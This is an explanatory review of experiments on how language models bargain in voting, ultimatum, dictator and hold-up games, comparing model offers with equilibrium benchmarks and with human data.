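# How general-purpose language models respond to social incentives in bargaining games

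## What counts as a strategic response to a social incentive

Developers train a general-purpose language model on a broad collection of text, then tune it to serve as an assistant. Companies now use these models as agents, which choose actions instead of only answering questions. In bargaining, the actions are offers, votes, messages and contributions to a common fund, and the other parties are often language models too. The model then faces social incentives, which are gains and losses that depend on how other parties will treat it. They can reject its offer, form an alliance against it or shut it out. Economists have long studied how people respond to these incentives using bargaining games, which are small negotiations with fixed rules and known payoffs, and researchers now run the same games with language models.

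In one bargaining game, three parties must divide 100 points. One party, the proposer, suggests a division, and all three vote on it. If the vote fails, each party gets its fallback payoff, which in this example is zero. Under majority rule, two votes are enough, so the proposer and one partner can split all the points and leave the third party with nothing. The two form a coalition, a group that acts together and can decide the outcome without the rest, and leaving out the third party is called exclusion. Under unanimity, the proposal needs all three votes, so the proposer has to offer the third party something too. A proposer that wanted only points would exclude the third party under majority rule and give it a share under unanimity. It is less obvious what a model would do after its developers have tuned it to be helpful and agreeable.

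In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) tested GPT-4.1 in self-play, meaning that copies of the model played all three representatives. Each was instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, every one at some group's expense; under unanimity, two passed. This gap could arise even if the agents did not respond to the voting rule. Suppose the proposer makes identical offers under both rules, and each of the other two parties independently votes yes four times in five, whatever the rule. Then 96 percent of proposals pass under majority rule and 64 percent under unanimity. Identifying a response therefore requires examining the offers and votes themselves and finding out what influenced them.

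### What training prepares an assistant for

Developers train these assistants in stages. In the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. In the second, instruction tuning, it trains the same way on examples of requests paired with good answers. The next stage uses human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming problems, where training strengthens whatever led to a solution that passes the checks. These stages don't usually involve an opponent who can refuse a deal.

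The first stage of such a model's training includes many examples of social incentives, in game theory textbooks, reports of laboratory experiments, accounts of strikes and treaties, and records of people haggling. It is hard to establish what the later stages include. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5, a model of June 2026, as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which could cover almost anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Claude Fable 5.1, lists coding, knowledge work and problem-solving as the areas of advance. Outsiders can also check less than they once could. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored developers' openness out of 100 and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most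 opaque subjects.

For most recent models, nobody outside the company that trained them can rule out that some training tasks involved several agents with opposed interests. So "not designed for social incentives" can only mean that negotiation was not the declared aim of the training.

Unlike general-purpose language models, some systems are built for negotiation. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers make and break alliances. According to *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), Cicero's training relied on equilibrium search, with up to 448 graphics processors generating games. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. The paper's own system, also called DipLLM, uses a search method that starts from a model of how humans play, τ, and an estimate Q of the reward each move would bring given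 how the others currently play. The method sets the probability of a move a in proportion to exp(β log τ(a) + Q(a)), where β controls how closely the result follows human play. The researchers trained a language model to approximate the resulting choices. Trained on 1.5 percent as much data as Cicero needed, DipLLM beat Cicero in the version of the game without messages.

If DipLLM abandons a weakening neighbour, its training objective explains this, because the training rewarded moves according to what the other players would do. When a general assistant appears to do the same thing, researchers would first need to prove that it is the same behaviour, and then find a different kind of explanation for it.

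### Changing only the incentive

Proof that a response is strategic has to be counterfactual. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a purpose-built plug, but it would not change if the pipe were widened. A firm, by contrast, sets a new price when it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. Observing either one only in its normal surroundings would not reveal this difference.

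Their definition requires that the system be able to learn of the change, a condition that matters for language models. A thermostat will not adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, and a game-playing program generally will not adapt once its training has ended. A language model's parameters are also fixed during a game, so the whole test takes place inside the prompt. The prompt can state the new rule in plain words, as an experimenter would to a person, and the model can condition its choice on that statement.

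Here, a strategic response means a change in an agent's behaviour, in the direction that serves its goal, when only the social incentive changes. The classic test compares the ultimatum game with the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. The dictator game is the same, except that the responder cannot reject. A proposer who gives 40 percent in the ultimatum game and 5 percent in the dictator game is reacting to the threat of rejection. A proposer who gives 40 percent in both is not, even if the ultimatum offer looks shrewd on its own.

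Behaviour can also change for the wrong reason, and *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) shows how to detect this. In Foster's game, Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. Row wants the choices to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants them to differ. Column earns 2 units for a mismatch and 1 for a match. Row earns 1 for a mismatch, 2 for a match on Bottom and Right, and k for a match on Top and Left, and the experimenter raises k from 2 to 4 to 8. In equilibrium, each player randomises so that the other expects the same payoff from either choice. Column's payoffs do not depend on k, so Row should keep choosing Top half the time. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects qk + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. Column should therefore choose Left less often as k rises, even though only Row's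 payoff has changed.

Foster gave this game to six models from 2026, in fresh conversations and without telling them to maximise anything. With reasoning switched on, all six pursued their own prize as Row, choosing Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies at k = 8. That is a response to an incentive, but not a social one, and a Column player who anticipates it can exploit Row. The Column role is more informative because k never affects Column's own earnings, so any change in Column's choices must be a response to Row's prize. Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose Left less often when k rose from 2 to 4, but hardly changed between 4 and 8, although the equilibrium share of Left falls from a quarter to an eighth. GPT-6 Luna reduced its share of Left from 33.6 to 23.1 percent between 4 and 8. Nemotron 3.5 stayed near 47 percent because it picked whichever action the prompt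 listed first in 95.5 percent of its replies as Column. There is real but partial evidence that most of these models respond to the opponent's incentive.

Nemotron's habit also explains why the word "only" in the definition is hard to satisfy. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) separates the payoff-relevant features of a prompt from everything else. In an ultimatum game, the stake, the permitted offers and the consequences of rejection are payoff-relevant, while the choice between calling the proposer "Employee 47" and "Player A" is not. The counterfactual test can therefore be run in reverse, by changing only the story and checking that behaviour stays the same. Across seven economic games, behaviour often changed, and rules fitted to choices under one set of stories frequently predicted choices less well under another. The models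 tested were mostly small or old (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3, two versions of Llama 3.1 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which did better than the others). *Same Game, Different Story* (Gharagozlou, 2026) makes a similar point about business and friendship framings, using the still older GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. These results leave open how far the newest models share the weakness. Even so, an experimenter who compares majority with unanimity should change only the sentence that states the rule and repeat the comparison under several stories, since this takes little extra work.

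Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves each player's best move unchanged. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, though both would do better if both cooperated. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large cooperated at different rates depending on the scale. Showing that a model's behaviour changes when payoffs are rescaled is therefore a weaker finding than showing that it changes with the model's strategic position. Foster's newer models, in a different game, were less sensitive to scale. A tenfold rise in all prizes moved no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points.

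### What "as if" leaves open

None of these tests examines the model's internal states. Saying that a model behaves as if it wanted to avoid exclusion means that this description predicts what the model will do when the risk of exclusion changes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing a system the intentional stance. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) defines the idea mathematically using only externally observable behaviour. It treats the stance as optional and allows that many different interpretations of one system as an agent may fit equally well.

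An optional description still has content if it can fail to fit the behaviour it describes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, in three areas that included transcripts of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time; for weaker models they did much worse. "Belief" is therefore a useful summary of the stronger models' behaviour, though it would not have been if their answers had been incoherent.

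Huynh and colleagues, by contrast, state that such behaviour reflects no genuine intentions or internal goals. Records of play cannot establish whether this is true. The answer matters little for bargaining, because a party that a model leaves out loses the same amount either way.

### A benchmark for three players

Judging whether behaviour moves in the right direction, and far enough, requires knowing what a payoff-maximising agent would do. For divisions decided by vote, *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) provides the standard answer. In the version for three equal players, a random draw gives each player the same chance of being chosen to propose a division of a sum worth 1. All three vote. If the proposal passes, the game ends. If it fails, the sum is multiplied by a discount factor d between 0 and 1, and a new draw picks the next proposer.

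The solution works backwards from what each player can expect if an offer is rejected. Before any draw, the three players are in identical positions, so if the whole sum is shared out among them, each expects a third of it. After a rejection the sum is worth d, so each expects d/3. Under both voting rules, a player who cares only about points therefore accepts any share of at least d/3 and rejects anything less.

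What differs is how many votes the proposer must buy. Under majority rule one is enough, since the proposer votes for the proposal too. The cheapest winning offer gives d/3 to one partner and nothing to the other, which produces the split

(1 − d/3, d/3, 0).

Under unanimity the proposer pays both:

(1 − 2d/3, d/3, d/3).

The assumption that each player expects a third holds under both rules. Under majority rule, a player proposes with probability 1/3 and otherwise has an even chance of being the chosen partner, so the expected share is (1/3)(1 − d/3) + (2/3)(1/2)(d/3) = 1/3. Under unanimity, it is (1/3)(1 − 2d/3) + (2/3)(d/3) = 1/3. With d = 0.9, the split is 0.70/0.30/0 under majority rule and 0.40/0.30/0.30 under unanimity. An accepting partner gets 0.30 in both cases, but under majority rule the proposer keeps the 0.30 that the third player would get under unanimity. The same logic applies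 to larger groups. With n members and q required votes, each partner gets d/n and the proposer keeps 1 − (q − 1)d/n, according to the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020).

The benchmark depends partly on how indifferent players vote. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, point out that if they vote no, the proposer must add the smallest possible increment, which in their experiment turned 30 percent into 31. A larger assumption is that strategies are stationary, so that nobody punishes or rewards others for earlier rounds. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* notes that without this assumption, a big enough group of patient players can sustain any division as an equilibrium. Stationarity makes the expected payoffs in the fixed-sum game unique, a result that Evdokimov (2026) recovers within a more general theorem in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of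 Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*. The benchmark also assumes that players are symmetric. Eraslan and Merlo (2017), in *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?*, show that when players bring different surpluses, unanimity can produce more unequal outcomes than majority rule. An experimenter who gives the agents unequal positions therefore has to solve the new game before calling an unequal split under unanimity a mistake.

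### Other reasons for the same behaviour

A model that excludes the third party under majority rule and includes it under unanimity may have worked out what the rule implies. It may instead be showing a human-like habit, recalling known results, obeying the goal in its instructions, or acting on a fixed preference for fairness. Most of these four alternatives would produce different behavior in the three-player game, provided the experimenter varies d as well as the rule.

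| Source of the offers | Majority, d = 0.9 | Unanimity, d = 0.9 | Unanimity, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron–Ferejohn equilibrium | 0.70 / 0.30 / 0 | 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.67 / 0.17 / 0.17 |
| Practised human players in Miller and Vanberg | about 0.6 / 0.4 / 0 | proposer keeps 0.31 to 0.40 | – |
| Reciting the published d = 0.9 answer | 0.70 / 0.30 / 0 | 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.30 |
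| Equal shares always | thirds | thirds | thirds |

Habit is the hardest explanation to separate from strategy, because people respond to incentives too. A model that imitated experienced human bargainers would pass the counterfactual test without calculating anything, so the test has to look for places where people depart from the payoff-maximising answer. One is in Foster's game, where 96 percent of human Row players in the original laboratory study chose Top at the highest prize, almost exactly the models' figure. In the three-player game, a partner's share nearer 0.4 than 0.3 would be a sign of imitation. Beginners are the fairer human comparison, because a model given the game in a fresh conversation has had no practice at it. About half of the proposals that Miller and Vanberg's Oxford students made in the first majority-rule period were equal three-way splits, and most proposers learned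 to leave somebody out only with practice.

The 1989 model and the exact figures for d = 0.9 have been in print for years, so a language model may simply recall them. Setting d to 0.83 changes the majority split to roughly 0.72/0.28/0, and a model that still answers 0.70/0.30/0 is reciting the published result. A model could also reach the new split by putting 0.83 into a remembered formula, so a stricter test changes the structure of the game. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable game. Alice, Bob and Carol propose in that order under majority rule, the sum does not shrink, and if all three proposals fail they receive fallback payoffs of, say, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In the last round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 0.2 and keep 0.8. Bob, who proposes just before Carol, can therefore also win Alice's vote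 with 0.2, which leaves Carol nothing. Carol then has no reason to vote down a first proposal that gives Alice the entire sum. A model that judges bargaining strength by the fallback payoffs will wrongly take Carol to be the strongest player.

A model may also split selfishly because it was told to. Ali's prompts told each representative to get the best payoff for its group, while Foster's only described the earnings. A selfish split under Ali's prompts therefore tells us little about what the model would do without that instruction. Following the instruction still takes some strategic reasoning, though, because the model isn't told that the voting rule lets it leave a party out, or which party to leave out. Experimenters can separate the effects of obedience and strategy by testing each voting rule with each goal, including no stated goal.

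A preference for equal shares predicts thirds under every rule, which seems to make it the easiest to detect, except under unanimity at d = 0.9, where the benchmark is also close to thirds. Generous offers there are weak evidence of either fairness or strategy. Miller and Vanberg noticed the same problem with people, who kept making fair offers only under the rule where those offers nearly matched equilibrium play. Lowering d to 0.5 widens the gap between equal shares and the unanimity benchmark, as the table's last column shows.

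An equal offer does not prove that a player prefers equality. Agranov and colleagues had students play majority games of one, two or three rounds. Among the Caltech students' offers to a single weak partner, 9 percent were equal splits in the one-round games, and the proposer kept 77 percent on average. In three-round games with a clearly weak partner, 62 percent of these offers were equal, and the proposer kept little more than half. The change came from the longer game rather than from kinder proposers. It was harder to see who was weak, and voters began to weigh fairness, so an equal offer became a sensible hedge. An assistant that proposes equal thirds under majority rule may have acquired a preference for equality in its tuning, or it may have failed to work out how little its partners could demand. Researchers can start to distinguish these explanations with the one-round game, which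 requires almost no strategic calculation.

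## The threat that an offer will be rejected

A proposer in the ultimatum game chooses between gambles. Call the sum 1, the share offered to the responder s, and the probability that the responder accepts it F(s). The proposer keeps 1 − s if the responder accepts and gets nothing otherwise, so a proposer who wants only money maximises

(1 − s)F(s).

Suppose an offer of share s is accepted with probability F(s) = min(1, 2.5s). The chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of 40 percent. Below 40 percent, the proposer's expected payoff is 2.5s(1 − s), which rises with s. Above 40 percent, acceptance is already certain, so offering more only lowers the proposer's payoff. The best offer is 0.4, with an expected payoff of 0.6. An offer of 0.2 would leave the proposer with 0.8 half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.4. In the dictator game, F(s)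 is 1 for every offer, and the same player gives 0. The 40-point gap between the two games measures the response to the threat of rejection. A proposer whose partners hold a veto in a three-party vote faces the same trade-off.

The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers should depend on what the proposer believes about the responder. If responders are sure to accept 20 percent, with F(s) = min(1, 5s), the best ultimatum offer falls to 20 percent. If they accept any positive amount, as players who care only about money would, the best offer is the smallest coin and behaviour in the two games is almost the same. A tiny ultimatum offer can therefore be strategic. An offer above half is harder to justify, because the best offer is never more than half when the chance of acceptance rises in a straight line from zero until it reaches 1.

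People offer more when the other player can reject the offer. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reports an average human offer of 40 percent across 37 ultimatum studies. In dictator games, where the recipient cannot refuse, people give about 28 percent, a 2011 figure that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use for comparison in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. This suggests that the threat of rejection adds about 12 percentage points and that people would give most of their ultimatum offer without it, although the two averages come from different studies with different subjects.

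A model can match the human average without responding to the threat of rejection. Among the 25 models that Affonso tested, Anthropic's offered 40 to 50 percent, and OpenAI's newest offered less. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), one of twelve models matched the human mean of 40 percent.

### Ten models in both games

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models in both games. They borrowed the instructions from a 2011 experiment in which Andersen and colleagues had villagers in Northeast India divide sums of 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc added a stake of 200,000 rupees and told the model that it already owned either nothing or 493 rupees. They queried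 each model 150 times for each of the 20 combinations of game, stake and wealth level. The prompts for both games asked the model to respond as if it were human and pointed out that the smallest possible offer could earn the proposer the most money.

The queries ran from February 2025 to January 2026, so these models are now a few generations old. Two of the model names are also uncertain, because the paper lists GPT-5's technical identifier for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5's for Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows the average percentage of the stake that each model gave, with the five stakes weighted equally.

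| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Stakes at which the ultimatum offer was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 45 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 37 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 | 19 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 25 | 4 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 37 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 35 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 22 | 0 of 5 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35 | 5 | 0 of 5 |
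| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 1 of 5 |

The first five models offered more when the responder could refuse, apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo at the largest stake. The average gaps for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1 are about the size of the human one, but GPT-5.1's gap varied greatly with the stake. At 2,000 rupees it gave 13 percent as dictator and offered 43 percent as proposer, while at 200,000 rupees it gave 47 percent and offered 48 percent. Nothing in the game explains why the threat of refusal mattered so much at the smaller stake and hardly at all at the larger one.

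A larger stake gives the proposer a reason to offer a smaller share, because the responder gives up more money by rejecting the same percentage. The Indian villagers' offers fell from 24 percent of the smallest stake to 12 percent of the largest. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily as the stake grew.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Polachek and colleagues print two examples, both for a stake of 20 rupees. In each, the model looks for the smallest offer that won't be refused. It writes that people often reject offers below 20 percent and that proposers tend to offer 30 to 40 percent, then considers several amounts, including 1, 4 and 8 rupees, and settles on 5. This is recognisably the trade-off between 1 − s and F(s), with F estimated from memory. In the second example the model also reasons about the instructions, writing that "the experiment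 is nudging me towards offering 1". Both offers are higher than the model's most common offer, which was 1 rupee.

Written reasoning may well make this kind of calculation more likely. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models choices between a sure sum and a gamble, and found that the models favoured the option with the higher expected value more when reasoning was switched on. A proposer's choice of s is also a gamble, but the odds are unstated, so the model has to estimate how likely the responder is to accept.

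### Giving more to someone who cannot refuse

The other five models, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4, Kimi K1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, mostly gave more to a receiver who could not reject their offer than to one who could. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models do not grasp the strategic nature of the ultimatum game, but their figures make this doubtful for at least two of the models. At stakes of 20 and 200 rupees, Kimi K1.5 offered exactly one rupee in the ultimatum game every time, which is the right offer if the proposer believes that the responder will accept anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro also stayed close to the minimum. Kimi's behaviour is strange in the dictator game, where it gave away between 25 and 47 percent for no return.

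A taste for equality could explain some of the generosity. The standard way to model it is a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. A player's utility is

own payoff − α × (amount by which the player is behind) − β × (amount by which the player is ahead).

Here α measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and β how much it dislikes having more. A dictator who gives s, up to half, keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so its utility is

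V(s) = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) − (1 − 2β)s.

If β is below one half, the dictator's utility falls as s rises, so the dictator gives nothing, whereas a dictator with β above one half gives half. Giving more than half never helps, since the dictator then gives up more money and also ends up with less than the other player.

As a proposer in the ultimatum game, the same player maximises V(s)F(s), because a refusal leaves both players with nothing and a utility of zero. With β above one half, V(s) and F(s) both rise or stay level until the offer reaches half, so the player offers half in both games. A model that splits equally whether or not the responder can refuse may therefore understand the games and simply prefer equal splits.

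The same function cannot explain why GPT-4 gave 49 percent as dictator but offered 22 percent as proposer. A player that likes an even split best when nobody can refuse should never offer less as proposer, because a lower offer would give it a division it likes less and a greater risk of ending with nothing. This holds for any fixed preference over final divisions, not only Fehr and Schmidt's formula, provided the player prefers its favourite division to both players getting nothing and does not expect higher offers to be rejected more often.

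Something other than a taste for equal outcomes must therefore have changed between the two games. A player might also care about the procedure, and feel responsible for a receiver who has no say but not for a responder who can reject the offer. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompts differ. The ultimatum prompt contains a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, and that the proposer should therefore offer the minimum. Andersen and colleagues had written their instructions to draw out low offers. The dictator prompt also recommends the minimum, but in two sentences and without any argument about the other player. The dictator game therefore removed much of the case for a low offer along with the right to refuse, so the two games differ in more than the incentive.

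The extra passage probably pushed ultimatum offers down, so the five models that still raised theirs provide stronger evidence of a response than the raw gaps suggest. The experiment does not show whether the five that lowered theirs misunderstood the game or followed the advice.

Other details of the wording also had large effects. In a second version of the ultimatum prompt, the researchers repeated the request to respond as a human just before the model answered. This raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 points, to the level of its gifts in the dictator game. It raised Opus 4.1's offers by 21 points and GPT-4's by 15, left GPT-5.1's unchanged, and lowered Sonnet 4.5's to exactly 30 percent in every reply. The 493 rupees of prior wealth, which made no significant difference to the villagers, lowered GPT-4's and Kimi's offers by about 15 points, even though wealth that the responder cannot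 touch gives a money-maximising proposer no reason to offer less.

Sonnet 4.5's results also show that repeating a query can add little information. As dictator, the model gave exactly half in all 300 replies at each of three stakes (20, 200 and 200,000 rupees), and exactly 20 percent at 2,000. Three hundred identical replies establish what the model does with one prompt, but are almost no evidence of what it would do with a slightly different one. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) proposes running dictator games under several system prompts and several neutral rewordings of each task, which is a better use of the same effort.

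Two other studies show how much such changes can alter a model's behavior. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave 46 percent as dictator with a neutral prompt, 49 percent when one word made its role generous and 22 percent when the word made it selfish. They also found internal features that, when adjusted, changed both its dictator gifts and its ultimatum offers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small models. Replacing a free choice of amount with a list of 21 options significantly changed the answers in 55 percent of model-task combinations. With the free choice, GPT-4o gave $50 of $100 in every dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, and accepted as little as $1 as a responder, when it could reject the offer.

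*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Fehr and Schmidt's terms. It estimates α, the aversion to being behind, at about 0.45 and β, the aversion to being ahead, at about 0.54 for a Gemma model, whereas people usually dislike being behind more. A β just above one half predicts equal splits in both games. The estimate of α is harder to reconcile with the study's finding that Gemma accepted any positive offer, because a responder offered a share s, with utility s − α(1 − 2s), should refuse any offer below α/(1 + 2α), which is 24 percent here.

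### Who is on the other side

A proposer's beliefs about the responder can change while the rules and payoffs stay the same. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested this by varying whether the responder was a human or another AI. They also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a human, and set stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. In short prompts, they described the rules and asked how much to propose and why, without giving advice on strategy or stating a goal. The six models ranged from two small open ones, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, to GPT-5 mini. They ran each combination at least 50 times and discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers.

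| Model | Average offer (%) | Average minimum accepted (%) | Change in offer when the stake rises tenfold (points) | Change in offer when the responder is human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 | 0 | +7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 | +6 | −24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1 | 16.5 | −5 | +27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 | −9 | −2 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 | −5 | +7 |
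| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 | −13 | +13 |

Four models offered more to humans than to AIs. The small drop for Llama 3.3 is not statistically significant. Gemma offered humans much less than it offered AIs. The higher offers to humans could be strategic if humans refuse low offers more readily than AIs do, but they could also come from tuning that made the models kinder to people. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it has no dictator condition.

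The proposer's identity affected Llama 3.3's offers far more than the responder's did. When the model played for itself, it gave nearly everything away. When it advised a human, its offers were about 72 points lower. The responder could refuse in both cases, so the threat of rejection doesn't explain the difference. The model's average offer of 44 percent looks like a human average, but almost none of its offers were near that figure.

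The offers above half are the most surprising result. In the studies that Araujo and Uhlig cite, people most often offer an even split, which no responder with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences would refuse. Many of the models' written explanations describe refusal as the main danger and recommend conceding more to avoid it. Mistral, advising a human who faced an AI, suggested keeping $1 and giving away $9. A proposer would do this if it maximised F(s) and ignored 1 − s. These models may be responding to the threat of rejection in the right direction but conceding far too much. However, as the researchers warn, the explanations are weak evidence of how the models reached their offers.

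As responders, most of the models had low minimum acceptable offers. GPT-5 mini's minimum was close to zero at every stake, as the textbook equilibrium requires, while Mistral's was nearly half. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), a theoretical study of human play, shows that people who give enough weight to the question "what if everyone acted like this?" will not propose offers that they would refuse. All six models met this condition, with average offers 7 to 34 points above their own average minimums. A proposer who wanted only money and expected to face a copy of itself, however, would offer no more than the copy's minimum.

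Araujo and Uhlig measured forgone payoff by comparing what the proposer would earn with the most it could have earned. They assumed that a human responder accepts only offers of 25 percent or more. For an AI responder, they used the model's own average minimum in the same setting. Playing for itself, GPT-5 mini gave up about 8 percent of the attainable payoff against an AI and 60 percent against a human. It had raised its offer to humans to roughly 18 percent, but this was still usually below the assumed threshold.

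These percentages are fragile because the threshold is sharp. When GPT-5 mini advised a human who faced an AI, the estimated loss was 96 percent, although its offers and the matching minimums were both typically below 1 percent of the stake. A difference of a fraction of a percent decided whether the formula counted the entire payoff as lost. The formula also counts reasonable caution as a loss. If the true acceptance curve is min(1, 2.5s), where s is the share offered, the best offer is 40 percent, yet the formula would score that offer as giving up a fifth of the attainable payoff. The finding that these models forgo money is sound for those that offer more than half, but much less certain for the rest.

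### Investing before the offer arrives

The hold-up problem adds an earlier decision to the ultimatum game. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but doesn't change its value to anyone else. The buyer then names a price, which the seller can accept or refuse. If the seller has adapted the product and the buyer offers $1,000, the seller loses $7,000 by accepting and $8,000 by refusing. A seller who cares only about money would accept, and the buyer knows this. A seller who expects the low offer therefore never adapts the product, and the two sides lose the $4,000 that adaptation would have added ($22,000 − $10,000 − $8,000).

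In October 2026, *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues) tested whether newer models anticipate this. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played sales and procurement agents told to maximise their own firm's profit. The researchers ran 96 business scenarios with three pairings: Opus selling to Sol, Sol selling to Opus, and Sol selling to Sol. Each game used one of five sets of rules, or regimes. Human figures for four of these regimes come from a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz (2011).

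| Regime | What happens after the seller's decision | Human pairs with adaptation | Model games with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Buyer names a price; seller accepts or refuses | 41.5% | 0 of 288 |
| Reference price | The same, with 15 mentioned as a common, non-binding price | – | 0 of 288 |
| Fixed price | The sale takes place at 15 automatically | 23.4% | 0 of 288 |
| Option | Buyer may buy at 15; otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% | 288 of 288 |
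| Renegotiable option | Buyer may buy at 15 or name another price | 67.2% | 0 of 288 |

The models' choices match the equilibrium exactly. Under the plain option, the buyer will pay 15 for an adapted unit worth 22 but not for an unadapted one worth 10, so adapting earns the seller 15 − 8 = 7. If the buyer can let the option lapse and name its own price, the seller can no longer count on getting 15 for an adapted unit. Under the fixed price, the seller gets 15 whether or not it adapts, so it has no reason to adapt. The buyer would then pay 15 for a unit worth 10, and every model buyer refused to sign.

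Whether they had no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option, sellers said they expected adapting to bring in no more than 0.29 in extra revenue on average, compared with 15 under the plain option. No seller adapted in those three regimes, so the main games could not test whether these low expectations were justified. The researchers therefore told new buyer agents that the seller had adapted and asked them for a price. None offered more than 1 for a unit worth 22. Some Opus buyers continuing their own earlier conversation offered more, and in 11 of 64 cases without a contract they offered at least the cost of adapting. On average, however, their extra payment for adaptation stayed far below that cost.

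Sellers also gave buyers no reason to offer more. The researchers told 768 seller agents that they had already adapted, then made them a low offer of either half the cost of adapting or 1. All 768 accepted. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, an α above 0.05 would have made a seller refuse 1 while the buyer kept 21. These sellers, which were instructed to maximise profit, showed no sign of the resentment that makes low offers risky between people. The buyers' tiny offers were therefore the best reply to the sellers they faced.

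When the researchers removed the profit instruction, every seller still adapted under the plain option and none did without a contract or under the renegotiable option, so obedience to that instruction does not explain the pattern by itself. The result was the same when they described the deal in ordinary business language without payoff formulas, and when they left out the statement that the parties would meet only once. The agents had commercial roles throughout, however, which may imply a goal. Across all the variants, including games with a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 5,194 sellers reached the decision whether to adapt in regimes where adapting was unprofitable, and two adapted. One was a DeepSeek seller that expected the buyer to pay the full 22. The buyer offered 1, and the seller accepted and lost 7.

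To test whether the models were just remembering that options protect investment and renegotiation undermines them, the researchers changed the numbers so that the plain option no longer made adapting worthwhile. If the option price in the original game were 9, for example, the buyer would buy even the unadapted unit, and adapting would only add cost. In another case, the option price was 21 and adapting cost 30, so the seller could secure the sale only at a loss. Of 185 sellers that faced such a decision, 184 did not adapt. Sellers relying on a remembered lesson about contracts would have adapted, so these sellers must have been using the numbers.

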